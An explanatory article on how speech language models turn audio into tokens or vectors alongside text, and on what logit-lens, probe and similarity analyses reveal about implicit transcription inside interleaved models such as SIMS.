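# How language models represent speech tokens alongside text, and what this means for interpretability

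## How speech and text come to share one sequence

A speech language model is a language model that takes in speech, produces it, or both. The older approach is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the speech and a separate text model responds to the transcript. The text model never receives what the transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's mood or which word was stressed. A speech language model receives the sound itself, converted into vectors in the same sequence as the text vectors.

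Developers usually build such a model by taking a finished text model and continuing to train it with speech. This is why these systems interest people who work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Most of that work so far concerns text. If speech ends up in the same vectors, some of the tools and findings should carry over, and some presumably won't. Working out which ones do requires a fairly exact understanding of how sound enters the sequence.

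### Text inside a language model

Before a text model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is often a single token. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry, and it first looks up the embedding of each token. In Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, each embedding has 3,072 numbers.

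The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 28 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward network works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it:

new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state, written h, is the vector at one position after one layer. The residual stream is the running sequence of these hidden states. Because each layer only adds to the stream, information that layer 3 adds can still be available to layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it.

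The model ends with an output layer, a matrix W_out with one row for each vocabulary entry. Multiplying it by the last hidden state gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a next token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The tokens don't have to be text. The layers need a vector of the right length at each position, and the output layer needs a list of options to choose from. A model can represent a piece of sound either as a code number with its own embedding or as a vector produced by another network. Most differences between speech language models stem from this choice.

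### Speech tokens by clustering

Digital speech often consists of 16,000 air-pressure readings per second. A single reading contains almost no information about words, so the first step is an encoder, a network that turns the waveform into a much shorter series of more useful vectors. A common choice is HuBERT, which Meta researchers released in 2021. *Representing Speech Through Autoregressive Prediction of Cochlear Tokens* (Tuckute, Kotar et al., 2025) describes HuBERT's training as an adaptation of the method used for the text model BERT. The trainers hide stretches of audio, and the network learns to predict, from the sound on both sides, which cluster each hidden piece belongs to. The clusters are also derived from the data, so the training needs no transcripts or other human labels.

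To get tokens out of HuBERT, developers freeze it, run it over many hours of speech, collect the vectors from one of its layers and group them with k-means, an algorithm that looks for K centre points such that every vector lies close to one of them. From then on, making tokens is a lookup. Each vector z gets the number of its nearest centre c:

token = the k that minimises ‖z − c_k‖²

*Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of several dozen audio tokenizers, gives this as the standard rule. The models that *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) analyses use 500 cluster centres for features from a multilingual HuBERT, so their speech vocabulary has 500 entries, with names like Hu14 and Hu62.

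Reducing speech to these tokens discards more than 99.9% of the recording's data. A choice among 500 options carries about 9 bits, so 25 tokens a second carry roughly 224 bits a second, compared with 256,000 for the raw recording (16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each). The tokens keep mostly the main differences between HuBERT's vectors. They also can't be converted directly back to sound, so developers have to train a separate decoder.

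### Speech tokens from a codec

Developers train a neural audio codec's encoder, quantiser (which picks the codes) and decoder together so that the decoded sound matches the original. One codebook of reasonable size is seldom enough for good sound, so most codecs use residual vector quantisation. The quantiser picks the entry in a first codebook nearest to the encoder's output, subtracts it, picks the entry in a second codebook nearest to what is left, and so on.

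This example uses vectors of two numbers and codebooks of four entries, whereas real codecs use long vectors and thousands of entries. The encoder outputs (3.4, 1.7) for one slice of audio. The first codebook holds (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 2). The second holds (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The third holds (0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, 0.1), (−0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1).

| Codebook | Vector to match | Nearest entry | Token | Left over |
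|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3.4, 1.7) | (4, 2) | 4 | (−0.6, −0.3) |
| Second | (−0.6, −0.3) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 3 | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| Third | (−0.1, 0.2) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 2 | (0, 0.1) |

The slice becomes the three tokens 4, 3, 2. The decoder adds the three entries back up and gets (3.4, 1.6), which misses by 0.1. After the first codebook alone the miss was 0.67. (The first row by itself is exactly what k-means would have done.)

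This scheme can express many combinations with few stored vectors. Mimi, the codec of the dialogue model Moshi, has 2,048 entries per codebook, so eight of its codebooks store 16,384 vectors and can express 2^88 combinations. The scheme also makes the tokens harder to interpret. Token 3 in the second codebook above means "a little down and to the left of the vector chosen from the first codebook", so it has no fixed meaning across slices of audio. The same is true of tokens from every later codebook.

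### What the tokens hold

Researchers sort speech tokens into two kinds. Onda, Futami and colleagues (2026) explain in *Phonological Tokenizer* that acoustic tokens keep the detail a decoder needs to rebuild the sound, while phonetic tokens mainly keep linguistic content. Codec tokens are the typical acoustic tokens, and HuBERT clusters are the typical phonetic ones. Many papers call phonetic tokens "semantic". Mousavi and colleagues keep that word for consistency, but explain in a footnote that these tokens are more accurately phonetic units and typically carry no semantic content.

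Good evidence supports the footnote. Tuckute and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors of the largest HuBERT model. The classifiers identified the phoneme with a weighted accuracy of 0.91 and the word with 0.85. But the distances between HuBERT's vectors for pairs of words had a correlation of only about 0.1 or less with human ratings of how similar the words are in meaning. So the vectors distinguish "water" from other words quite well but barely reflect that its meaning is close to that of "river". These results are for the vectors before clustering, which is unlikely to add information about meaning.

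*Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four codecs: EnCodec, DAC, Mimi and the tokenizer of Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio. The researchers cut single words out of audiobook recordings and measured distances between the codec's features for synonyms, such as "big" and "large", and for near-homophones, such as "accept" and "except". In all four codecs, the near-homophones were much closer together than the synonyms. To check that this reflected speech production, the researchers also compared the features with MRI films of speakers' vocal tracts. The features of Mimi and the MiMo tokenizer matched the shape of the airway more closely as more codebooks were included.

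Finally, they compared the vectors for speech with those for the matching text at the point where both enter the language model, using a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1. After they subtracted the score expected from randomly shuffled pairs, the similarity was 0.087 for Mimi and 0.054 for the MiMo tokenizer. Speech and text therefore have very little in common when they enter the model, so if they resemble each other in the middle of the network, the model's layers produced that resemblance.

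Some codecs try to capture both words and acoustic detail. Mimi's first codebook is trained to reproduce the features of WavLM, a relative of HuBERT, while the other codebooks encode acoustic detail. This should put words in the first codebook and voice and melody in the rest, but several groups have tested the division and found it incomplete.

In *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025) counted how often each codec token coincides with each of 100 HuBERT tokens. In SpeechTokenizer, a codec whose first codebook was trained directly from HuBERT, that codebook closely matches HuBERT, as expected. Speaker identity is barely detectable there but very clear by the fourth codebook. The later codebooks still hold linguistic content in both SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, even though Mimi's design includes a split meant to prevent this. Sadok and colleagues suspect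 this happens in Mimi because each of its tokens spans 80 milliseconds and so overlaps several HuBERT tokens.

Ballier, Saloev and colleagues (2026), in *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?*, examined those 80-millisecond slices. Of 52,749 tokens from the first codebook, 33,540 fell within a single speech sound and 18,795 covered two. A classifier given the tokens of all eight codebooks identified the speech sound correctly 68% of the time. It did worse with the first codebook alone, so the other codebooks must carry some of the phonetic information. When the researchers replaced the first codebook's tokens with arbitrary numbers and decoded the result, it sounded very similar to the original in a listening test, so the first codebook cannot be the only one that carries the words.

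Pitch is harder to recover from speech tokens. Ballier and colleagues took one sentence, "He arrived on time", and varied the last syllable in small steps. They could recover the syllable's duration from the tokens with 92% accuracy, but its pitch with only 15.5%. As they point out, a longer syllable produces more tokens, which makes duration easy to recover. The pitch result is still several times better than guessing, because the pitch classes were 10 Hz apart over a range from 100 to 490 Hz. Sadok and colleagues also found almost no trace of pitch when they plotted individual token embeddings. Yet a transformer that they trained on whole sequences of SpeechTokenizer's tokens estimated pitch with an average error of 6.48, compared with 4.60 for the same kind of network working from a spectrogram. Pitch seems to be spread over many tokens and codebooks, in a form that a simple method doesn't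 find.

Researchers have the same disagreement about HuBERT-style clusters. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) reports that the clusters retain plenty of information about the speaker, although researchers long assumed that clustering removed it and kept the linguistic content. Findings on prosody, the melody and timing of speech, conflict, partly because most studies evaluate the tokens by how well a later system performs.

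*Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (Lee, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of codecs. The researchers took 17 codecs, rebuilt speech from the first codebook, then from the first two, and so on, and ran automatic classifiers on each version. They measured how often each classifier gave the same result on the rebuilt speech as on the original recording, and recorded how much of the stack each trait needed to reach 90% of the full stack's agreement. The speaker's sex needed the least, followed by accent and emotion, while age group and voice quality needed the most. Laughter needed about 20% of the stack and a sneeze 50 to 60%. Codecs whose first codebook is trained to capture words, like Mimi's, kept more of most traits in that codebook on average than ordinary codecs did, though one would expect them to keep less. Because the study used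 classifiers instead of human listeners, and the emotion test had only ten speakers, the exact ordering is less certain than the general finding that traits are spread across the stack.

The terms "phonetic" and "acoustic" describe what a token emphasises. A language model that receives HuBERT clusters gets mostly information about speech sounds and some about the speaker. One that receives Mimi's full stack of codes gets nearly all the information in the audio, but possibly in a form that is hard to learn from. *What Makes a Good Speech Tokenizer for LLM-Centric Speech Generation?* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares language models trained on different tokenizers. BigCodec reconstructs sound better than FACodec, which keeps content, prosody and timbre in separate codes. But the language model trained on FACodec produced more intelligible speech. A speech recogniser misheard 6% of its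 words and nearly 14% of the BigCodec model's.

### Ten positions for one word

At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a word lasts 0.4 seconds on average. At 25 speech tokens a second, that word takes up ten positions in the sequence, while the same word in text often takes up only one.

Ten is near the low end. A codec with several codebooks produces one token per codebook for every slice of audio, so its token rate is the slice rate times the number of codebooks.

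| Tokenizer | Slices per second | Codebooks | Tokens per second | Tokens in a 0.4-second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters at 25 a second | 25 | 1 | 25 | 10 |
| WavTokenizer | 75 | 1 | 75 | 30 |
| Mimi | 12.5 | 8 | 100 | 40 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 50 | 8 | 400 | 160 |
| EnCodec | 75 | 8 | 600 | 240 |

Fan and colleagues estimate that a second of speech rarely carries more content than about 20 text tokens, and most speech carries far less. To correct the mismatch with the speech token rate, their model predicts a group of speech tokens from each hidden state. With twelve tokens per group, the language model takes 20 steps per second of speech instead of 240. The word error rate fell from 6.07% to 3.01%, though an automatic naturalness score also fell slightly. Many codec-based models similarly handle all the codebooks for one slice of audio in a single step, so the last column of the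 table is a worst case for sequence length.

Speech takes more tokens than text to convey the same words, so less of it fits in a model's context. Sternberg and colleagues train on sequences of 2,048 tokens, which hold less than a minute and a half of speech at 25 tokens a second. The same number of text tokens would take roughly ten minutes to read aloud.

Spreading a word over several speech tokens also makes interpretability harder. When a text model processes "kingdom", there is an obvious position to check for its representation of the word. In speech, the word covers several positions, the early ones come before most of its sound, and researchers don't know in advance which one will hold the representation. Sternberg and colleagues find a median of six speech tokens per word (many of the most common words are short), and in their main analysis they count a word as found if it appears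 at any of its positions. That is reasonable, but it gives speech several chances where text gets one, so the scores need a baseline. Their baseline is words of similar frequency that the speaker did not say.

### Interleaved models

The most direct way to join speech tokens to a text model is to enlarge its vocabulary. *Optimizing Speech Language Models for Acoustic Consistency* (2025) does this with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 262,000 text tokens. The developers add 4,096 speech tokens, one for each WavTokenizer code, plus two markers that indicate which kind of token comes next. They initialize each speech token's embedding from the average HuBERT vector for its code, passed through a small linear map, so that codes that sound alike begin near each other. Random initialization would also work. The expanded model has a single vocabulary and is trained to predict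 the next token, whether text or speech.

What it learns depends on the sequences it sees. An interleaved model trains on sequences that switch between speech and text, often within a sentence. Sternberg and colleagues give this example:

[TEXT] the monkey climbed [SPEECH] Hu14 Hu62 Hu9 ... Hu31 [TEXT] tree

Building a sequence that mixes speech and text requires a recording, its transcript, and the start and end times of each word, which a speech recogniser can supply. Stretches of words are then chosen at random and replaced with the corresponding speech tokens. In the training runs, these stretches average ten words and cover 30% of the words in total.

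Each word thus appears once, as either speech or text. A spoken "kingdom" is never followed by its written form, and the model is not trained to transcribe. The only pressure to connect the two forms comes from the points where the sequence switches between them. Predicting the text "tree" after a run of HuBERT codes is much easier if the model has identified the words those codes represent, and predicting the right codes after the text "the monkey climbed" is easier if it has learned what monkeys climb. Sternberg and colleagues report that the text token for the word being spoken then appears in the middle layers without any training to transcribe, an effect called implicit transcription.

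Interleaving speech with text helps a model recognise words but, in one experiment, made it less sensitive to how speech sounds. The Gemma-based model was trained in a speech-only and an interleaved version, both with a billion parameters and the same codec. Interleaving raised the score from 67.0% to 73.7% on a test of telling real spoken words from invented ones. It lowered the score from 90.0% to 83.5% on a test of whether the model prefers a recording with one speaker throughout to one where the speaker changes midway.

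Interleaving does not require discrete tokens. *Uni-Stream* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) alternates stretches of text with continuous speech vectors, at only 7.5 slices a second, in one model that both recognises and synthesises speech. But nearly all the interleaved models whose internals researchers have studied use discrete codes like those above.

### Encoder-and-adapter models

In the second design, an audio encoder turns the recording into a series of continuous vectors without using a codebook. A small trained network, called an adapter or projector, then maps each vector into the language model's text embedding space. From the first layer onwards, the model processes the mapped vectors as it does text embeddings, although they don't correspond to any vocabulary entry.

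Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio works this way, as does Ultravox, a family of open models that attach an encoder to existing text models such as Llama. Qwen2.5-Omni takes in speech by the same route and adds a second component, which receives input from the first and generates speech while the first generates text. The encoder usually comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, without its text-generating decoder. Whisper's encoder produces 50 vectors per second of audio, so the mismatch with text remains, and some adapters merge neighbouring vectors to reduce it.

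Continuous vectors lose nothing to quantisation, and the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) accordingly describes them as the option that emphasises fine acoustic detail. However, Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, and good transcription ignores the speaker's voice and mood, so it might discard the information that speech carries beyond the words.

In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether Whisper is the bottleneck by swapping the encoder. They connected two sizes of Whisper and three codec encoders (EnCodec, DAC-VAE and WavTokenizer, with the quantisers removed) to the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained an adapter for each in the same way. The codecs did worse on tasks that depend on more than words, where they should have done better if Whisper were the bottleneck. On emotion recognition, where a perfect score is 1, the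 larger Whisper scored 0.462 and the best codec 0.400, and the gap was wider on describing everyday sounds. The encoders differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training goals, but it does make it hard to attribute a model's failure to detect a speaker's tone to Whisper alone.

The two designs also differ in what the model learns to predict. An interleaved model has speech tokens in its output vocabulary and is trained to predict them, while a plain encoder-and-adapter model outputs only text and is never trained to continue the audio. This difference affects how to interpret results from the most popular interpretability tool.

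### Reading a hidden state

That tool is the logit lens, which a blogger under the name nostalgebraist introduced for text models in 2020. Normally the output layer acts only on the last hidden state. The logit lens applies it early, to the hidden state h at any position after any layer:

p = softmax(W_out Norm(h))

Norm is the rescaling step that the model always performs before its output layer. Applying Norm and the output layer to an intermediate state gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Because all layers add to the same residual stream, an intermediate state is often close enough to the final format for these probabilities to be sensible. Much of this method's appeal is that it needs no training, so there is no fitted classifier that might have learned the answer by itself.

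Two cautions apply to speech in particular. First, text tokens far outnumber speech tokens. Llama 3.2 has about 128,000 text tokens, so next to 500 speech tokens, a hidden state with no preference would still put more than 99% of its probability on text. Sternberg and colleagues guard against this by repeating their count with only the 200 most likely tokens. Second, in an encoder-and-adapter model whose vocabulary is all text, the lens can return only text, so a text result is informative there because of the particular word it contains, such as the one just spoken. In an interleaved model, the lens could also return speech tokens, so finding text instead is itself informative.

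The lens also finds only what already lines up with the output layer. A linear probe has a wider reach. Researchers collect hidden states for which they know some property, say the current word or the speaker's emotion, and fit a simple classifier:

p = softmax(A h + b)

Training changes only A and b, and the model stays frozen. High accuracy on new examples means that the hidden state encodes the property along some set of directions. Sternberg and colleagues train such probes on five million speech positions for each layer, with separate probes for the current word and the next one. Other researchers use networks called sparse autoencoders to look for directions without choosing a property first.

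A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, imagine a hidden state with just two numbers, the first tracking the word and the second the speaker's pitch. If every later layer multiplies the second number by zero, a probe would still recover the pitch perfectly, even though changing that number would not affect the output. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, while a probe can use any direction that carries the information. The logit lens has a milder form of the same problem, since later layers can overwrite a word that appears halfway through the model.

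Jo and colleagues found the clearest example of the gap between the information that can be read from a model's vectors and the information the model uses. On 15 sound tasks, they compared the scores of a linear probe on the encoder's vectors with the complete model's scores on a multiple-choice test. With the larger Whisper, the probe averaged 83% and the model 38%. The gap was largest on NSynth, a collection of single notes from musical instruments, where the probe scored 97% and the model 14%. Probes on the adapter and on the language model's layers, up to the last, also scored far higher than the model's answers, so the information was still present at the last layer.

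Some of that gap is unsurprising, because the model had been trained on transcription, emotions and everyday sounds, but not on naming instruments. On IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional speech that is much closer to the model's training, the probe scored 69% and the model 58%. Jo and colleagues then retrained only the rows of the output matrix that produce the answer letters, about 10,000 to 26,000 parameters depending on the task. Average accuracy across six tasks rose by 30 to 42 points, depending on the encoder. This retraining effectively turns the output layer into a probe, so it provides little evidence about whether the original model had been using the information. It does show that the information had reached the output layer at the position where the model answers, and that the original output layer could not reliably turn it into the right letter.

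To show that a model uses information in its hidden state, researchers have to change or remove that information and see whether the model's answer changes. Sternberg and colleagues state explicitly that they have not done this for implicit transcription.

All of these methods need access to hidden states, which in practice requires the model's weights. OpenAI and Google have offered models that take speech directly since 2024, including GPT-4o, but they do not release the weights. Published internal analyses therefore deal mainly with smaller open-weight models. Sternberg and colleagues' main results come from 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, and Jo and colleagues' come from a 4-billion-parameter language model.

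## Speech turned into text inside interleaved models

Sternberg and colleagues mostly analyse one model from SIMS, a family of interleaved models that Maimon, Hassid and colleagues built from existing text models in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025). Two of the three researchers who did the analysis had also worked on SIMS. The model starts from the 28-layer Llama 3.2-3B and was trained further on equal parts speech, text and interleaved sequences. How often it shows implicit transcription depends a good deal on the method used to look for the spoken word.

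### Speech, then text, then speech again

The crudest measurement, modality mass, concerns only which type of token a hidden state favours. At each position of a spoken word, the researchers apply the logit lens and add up the probabilities of all the text tokens, and separately those of all the speech tokens. They then keep the highest total that any position in the word reaches. For a word w at layer ℓ:

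text mass = max over positions i in w of Σ p(v | i, ℓ), summed over all text tokens v

Speech mass is the same measure for speech tokens. The two maximums can come from different positions, so they don't have to add up to 1. For example, a word with 90% text at one position and 90% speech at another would score 0.9 on both.

In the SIMS model, speech tokens dominate in layers 0 to 2 (layer 0 is the input embeddings), text tokens in layers 2 to 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28. When the input is written text, text tokens dominate in every layer.

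The lens readings at the two ends of the model are fairly easy to explain. Llama 3.2-3B uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score outputs, so at layer 0 the lens should more or less return the input speech token. Early readings call for some caution in any case, because nothing trains intermediate states to fit the output layer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how text models choose between scripts, makes this point and uses the lens only on the last ten layers. In the final layers, the model has to produce the next token, which in a stretch of speech is usually another speech token. The pattern is different in CosyVoice3, which generates speech from text. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) found mostly audio features in layers 16 to 20 and mostly text features in the final hidden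 state.

That leaves more than twenty layers in which speech positions favour text. Modality mass alone is weak evidence that anything interesting happens there, because text tokens far outnumber speech tokens. The three stages also appear when only the 200 most likely tokens are counted, but the imbalance remains, because random scores would put only about one speech token among those 200. The text tokens in the middle layers could therefore still be noise, so it matters which ones they are.

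### Three ways of finding the word

Sternberg and colleagues therefore look for the particular word that the speaker is saying, using three methods with different weaknesses.

The logit lens ranks every token in the vocabulary, but it can miss a lot because it depends on the output layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, a text model, the logit lens returned nothing interpretable before layer 21, while a trained version of it gave interpretable results in earlier layers.

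A second method compares hidden states with other hidden states. The researchers run the same model on ordinary written text, collect its hidden states for each word they plan to test and for some random other words, and average them, which gives one reference vector r for each word at each layer. At a speech position with hidden state h, they rank the words by cosine similarity:

similarity = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

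A word ranks high if h points in nearly the same direction as the model's average state for that word in written text. The idea comes from *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which developed it for image tokens. Across 15 models that take images as input, an automatic judge found 68% of image positions interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. LatentLens stores each occurrence of a word with its sentence, so it can return "clocks" together with "stone tower with gold clocks", while the speech version averages the occurrences and returns a single word.

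The third method is a linear probe, which the researchers train on recordings from the People's Speech corpus to choose among the 10,000 most frequent text tokens plus the test words. It deserves the most suspicion because it needs training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) recommends comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a made-up task that only the probe could have learned. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes did better in that comparison than larger ones, which is a reason to prefer a linear probe here.

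Each method produces a ranked list at every position and layer. A word counts as a hit if it is among the top ten at any of its positions, at any layer up to a given depth. If the tokenizer splits the word, only its first piece has to appear. Cumulative Recall@10 is the percentage of words with a hit, and the scores below count hits up to the last layer of the SIMS model.

| Method | Current word, synthesized | Current word, natural | Next word, synthesized | Next word, natural |
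|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% | 23.9% | 27.1% |
| Nearest text representation | 68.1% | 40.3% | 41.2% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% | 30.6% | 57.4% |

A text-to-speech program produces the synthesized speech by reading out 282 short prompts, each with a single correct ending, such as "The capital of France is". The natural speech consists of 2,100 utterances from seven public corpora. The next-word target is the word after the one being spoken.

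The rows aren't directly comparable because the methods choose from lists of different lengths. A longer list for natural speech may also explain the fall from 68.1% to 40.3% in the second row. With this method, control words, which the speaker did not say, scored less than half as high on natural speech as on synthesized speech, as we would expect if the list were longer.

Some of the natural speech may also have been familiar to the model, since five of the seven corpora supplied training data for it. With the nearest text representation, however, the other two corpora have the highest scores, when they should have the lowest if familiarity explained the result. VCTK, in which many speakers read sentences aloud, reaches 76.3%, and Flickr8k, which consists of spoken image captions, reaches 68.3%. The five training corpora range from 24.5% to 64.1%. Familiarity does seem to help the probe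 with next words. The probe reaches 70.9% on People's Speech, where it was trained, and between 39% and 58% on the rest.

In a SIMS-style model built from Qwen2.5-3B, the logit lens recovers 32.9% of current words in the synthesized prompts, about half the share it recovers in the Llama model. The probe recovers 87.1%, almost exactly the same as in Llama. Both models therefore encode which word is being spoken, but they differ in how far they encode it in a form the output layer can decode, so a low logit-lens score doesn't mean that the word is missing.

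### How much the counting helps

Recall@10 is a generous measure. A word with six positions in a 28-layer model has 168 lists of ten, and it counts as recalled if it appears in any one of them.

Sternberg and colleagues tried stricter rules on the SIMS model's logit-lens results. Counting only hits in the last quarter of a word's positions lowered recall from 61.7% to 38.6%. Recall was 33.9% with only the final position and 9.2% with only the first. Averaged over all positions of a word, the score was 22.9%. When a layer contained the word, it usually did so at only one or two positions.

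Words that reach the top ten also often leave it quickly. Only 37.7% of them stayed there for at least five layers in a row, and 17.3% for at least ten. The paper's title describes these models as working in text, which is a strong way to put it. Text tokens dominate for more than twenty layers, but at most positions the word being spoken is not among the leading ones. Some of the leading tokens are the next word or an unfinished word, but the paper doesn't account for all of them.

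The baseline tests whether the hits come from the number of chances to match or from a tendency of the method to return common words. For each spoken word, the researchers draw 20 control words that are about as frequent in written text and absent from the test, and score them over the same positions and layers. The control words score much lower than the spoken words, so neither explanation accounts for the hits. With the nearest text representation on synthesized speech, the spoken words reach 68.1% and the control words 14.8%. With the probe, the figures are 87.7% and 9.3%, and the logit lens also shows a large gap.

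The control does not rule out prediction from context. After "United", any competent language model assigns high probability to "Kingdom" or "States", even without any audio from the next word. A random word of the same frequency is unlikely there, so the control words would score low whether the model identified "Kingdom" from the audio or predicted it from context.

Other numbers in the paper suggest that guessing from context is unlikely to explain most of the effect. While the speaker is saying one word, the next word is in the logit lens's top ten 23.9% of the time, which is roughly how often context alone is enough. Once the speaker is saying that next word, the figure is 61.9%, and the difference presumably comes from the sound. The rise from 9.2% at a word's first position to 33.9% at its last fits this explanation, although the researchers note that imprecise word boundaries and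 short silences could also lower the first figure. A further test would be to splice an unexpected word into a recording and check whether it shows up in the middle layers as readily as the expected one.

### From "king" to "kingdom"

The role of sound is easier to see with single words, which have no context to guess from. When the researchers played "white" to the SIMS model, the logit lens first returned "why" and then "white". For "teacher" it returned "tea", then "teach", then "teacher". "Pakistan" began as "pack" and continued as "istan".

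We would expect these readings from a model that receives a word 40 milliseconds at a time. An early reading matches the sound so far but usually has the wrong meaning. Partway through "white", for example, the model has received sounds that match "why" but has not yet received the "t".

Some readings stay wrong. "Lime", for example, was read as "lie" and finally as "line". The error might begin before the language model, since "m" and "n" sound similar and sorting speech into 500 clusters could easily blur them, but the paper doesn't trace where it starts. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that such misreadings may contribute to the gap between a model's performance on speech and on text, but they present these examples as exploratory and don't report how common such errors are.

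The main illustration is the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is". As the word "Kingdom" comes in, the middle layers favour "king" and then "kingdom". Towards the end of the prompt they favour "London", which is not in the recording. The last layers favour speech tokens again. The published diagram labels only the most probable relevant token at each position, so it is tidier than the raw output.

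The same text-like states can hold an answer as well as a transcript. During the last word, the right answer reaches the logit lens's top ten in 41.6% of cases and ranks first in 23.2%. All the answer scores are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests that they come from 125 of the 282 prompts. If so, the 41.6% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

Across their prompts, the researchers found no consistent order between transcribing the word and predicting what follows, and they think the two may overlap. The London example looks a little like transcription first and prediction a few layers later.

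The same kind of anticipation appears in PersonaPlex, a model with a different design that takes in a user's speech and produces its own at the same time. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens while a user asked about the pros and cons of renewable energy. After "their", the middle layers decoded to "own" and "pro". After "pros" they decoded to "and", and after "and" they decoded to "con" and "cons". Text in the layers is expected because PersonaPlex is trained to produce text alongside its own speech, but here the model was silent and the text continued the user's sentence. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

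An experiment on Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model that receives continuous audio vectors, controls better for sound. The model can transcribe on request, so text in its middle layers does not count as implicit transcription. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it multiple-choice questions about recordings. They changed only the recording, replacing it with silence or another clip from the same category. The audio came before the written question, so the states at the audio positions could not contain anything from the options.

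The researchers then checked which option ranked highest at those positions in the middle layers. The correct option ranked highest 40.0% of the time with the real recording, 32.2% with the wrong recording, and 21.8% with silence, compared with 25% for guessing. So the sound affects what text is readable, though the effect over a similar clip is modest. Ten unrelated words, such as "banana" and "umbrella", almost never appeared. Copying hidden states from a run with the sound into a run without it restored most of the lost answers.

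Most of these clips contain sounds other than speech, so the result is stronger evidence for the general pattern than for transcription in particular. The readings also go beyond a transcript. When the material was entirely English, 38.5% of the top readings were Chinese words. In a clip about Richard Nixon, "water" and "gate" ranked first at neighbouring positions, even though the model's own transcript was garbled. These readings fit the semantic hub hypothesis, which proposes that language models bring different languages and kinds of input into a shared form in their middle layers.

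### Which training produces it

To find out where implicit transcription comes from, Sternberg and colleagues trained seven more versions of Llama 3.2-3B, varying the training data and whether the model started from the trained text model or from random weights. All eight models in the table have the same architecture. The scores are Recall@10 with the logit lens on the synthesized prompts.

| Starting point | Further training data | Current word | Next word | Answer |
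|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third interleaved (official SIMS model) | 61.9% | 23.9% | 41.6% |
| Text model | One-third interleaved (new run) | 48.8% | 15.3% | 26.4% |
| Text model | Two-thirds interleaved | 49.1% | 15.8% | 24.0% |
| Text model | Five-sixths interleaved | 2.7% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Text model | Speech and text, not interleaved | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
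| Random | Speech and text, not interleaved | 5.8% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Random | One-third interleaved | 2.2% | 5.8% | 7.2% |

Only the models with both text pretraining and a moderate amount of interleaved data show a clear effect. Training a text model on separate speech and text sequences isn't enough, presumably because the sequences never switch between speech and text, so training doesn't reward connecting the two. Interleaving without text pretraining isn't enough either, presumably because the model has no good representation of written words to connect the speech to.

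The scores at the bottom of the table also depend on how high the word must rank. The randomly initialised model without interleaving scores zero if the word must rank first, compared with 37.2% for the official model, but it reaches 25.3% if the word can be anywhere in the top 30, which might look like a weak version of the effect.

The official model and the new run nominally use the same recipe but differ by 13 points. Given that much variation, the small difference between one-third and two-thirds interleaved data is not meaningful. The collapse at five-sixths is too large to dismiss for the same reason. The researchers suggest that this much interleaving may shift the training distribution or leave too little training on pure speech and pure text. Since there is only one model at that setting, it's hard to tell whether the collapse reflects a general limit or a bad run.

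This comparison also has the problem that the Qwen model exposed, because the researchers used only the logit lens, the method that requires the fewest resources. A model that scored 2.7% might still encode the spoken word in a form that its output layer doesn't use, and a probe could have found it. The table shows only that, without both ingredients, the word does not appear in the middle layers as an ordinary text token.

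### The link with factual accuracy

A model that internally converts speech to text might be able to use facts it learned from written text. To test whether this conversion occurs together with the use of such facts, Sternberg and colleagues turned their prompts into pairs of spoken statements, such as "The color of a banana is yellow" and the same sentence with "red". A model gets a pair right if it gives the true statement a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

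They compared this accuracy with logit-lens recall across the official SIMS models and their own versions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. The correlation was 0.70 for the current word (p = 0.0053) and 0.65 for the next word (p = 0.0119), with p-values that correspond to 14 models. The 0.70 correlation is unlikely to be luck, but it could have many explanations.

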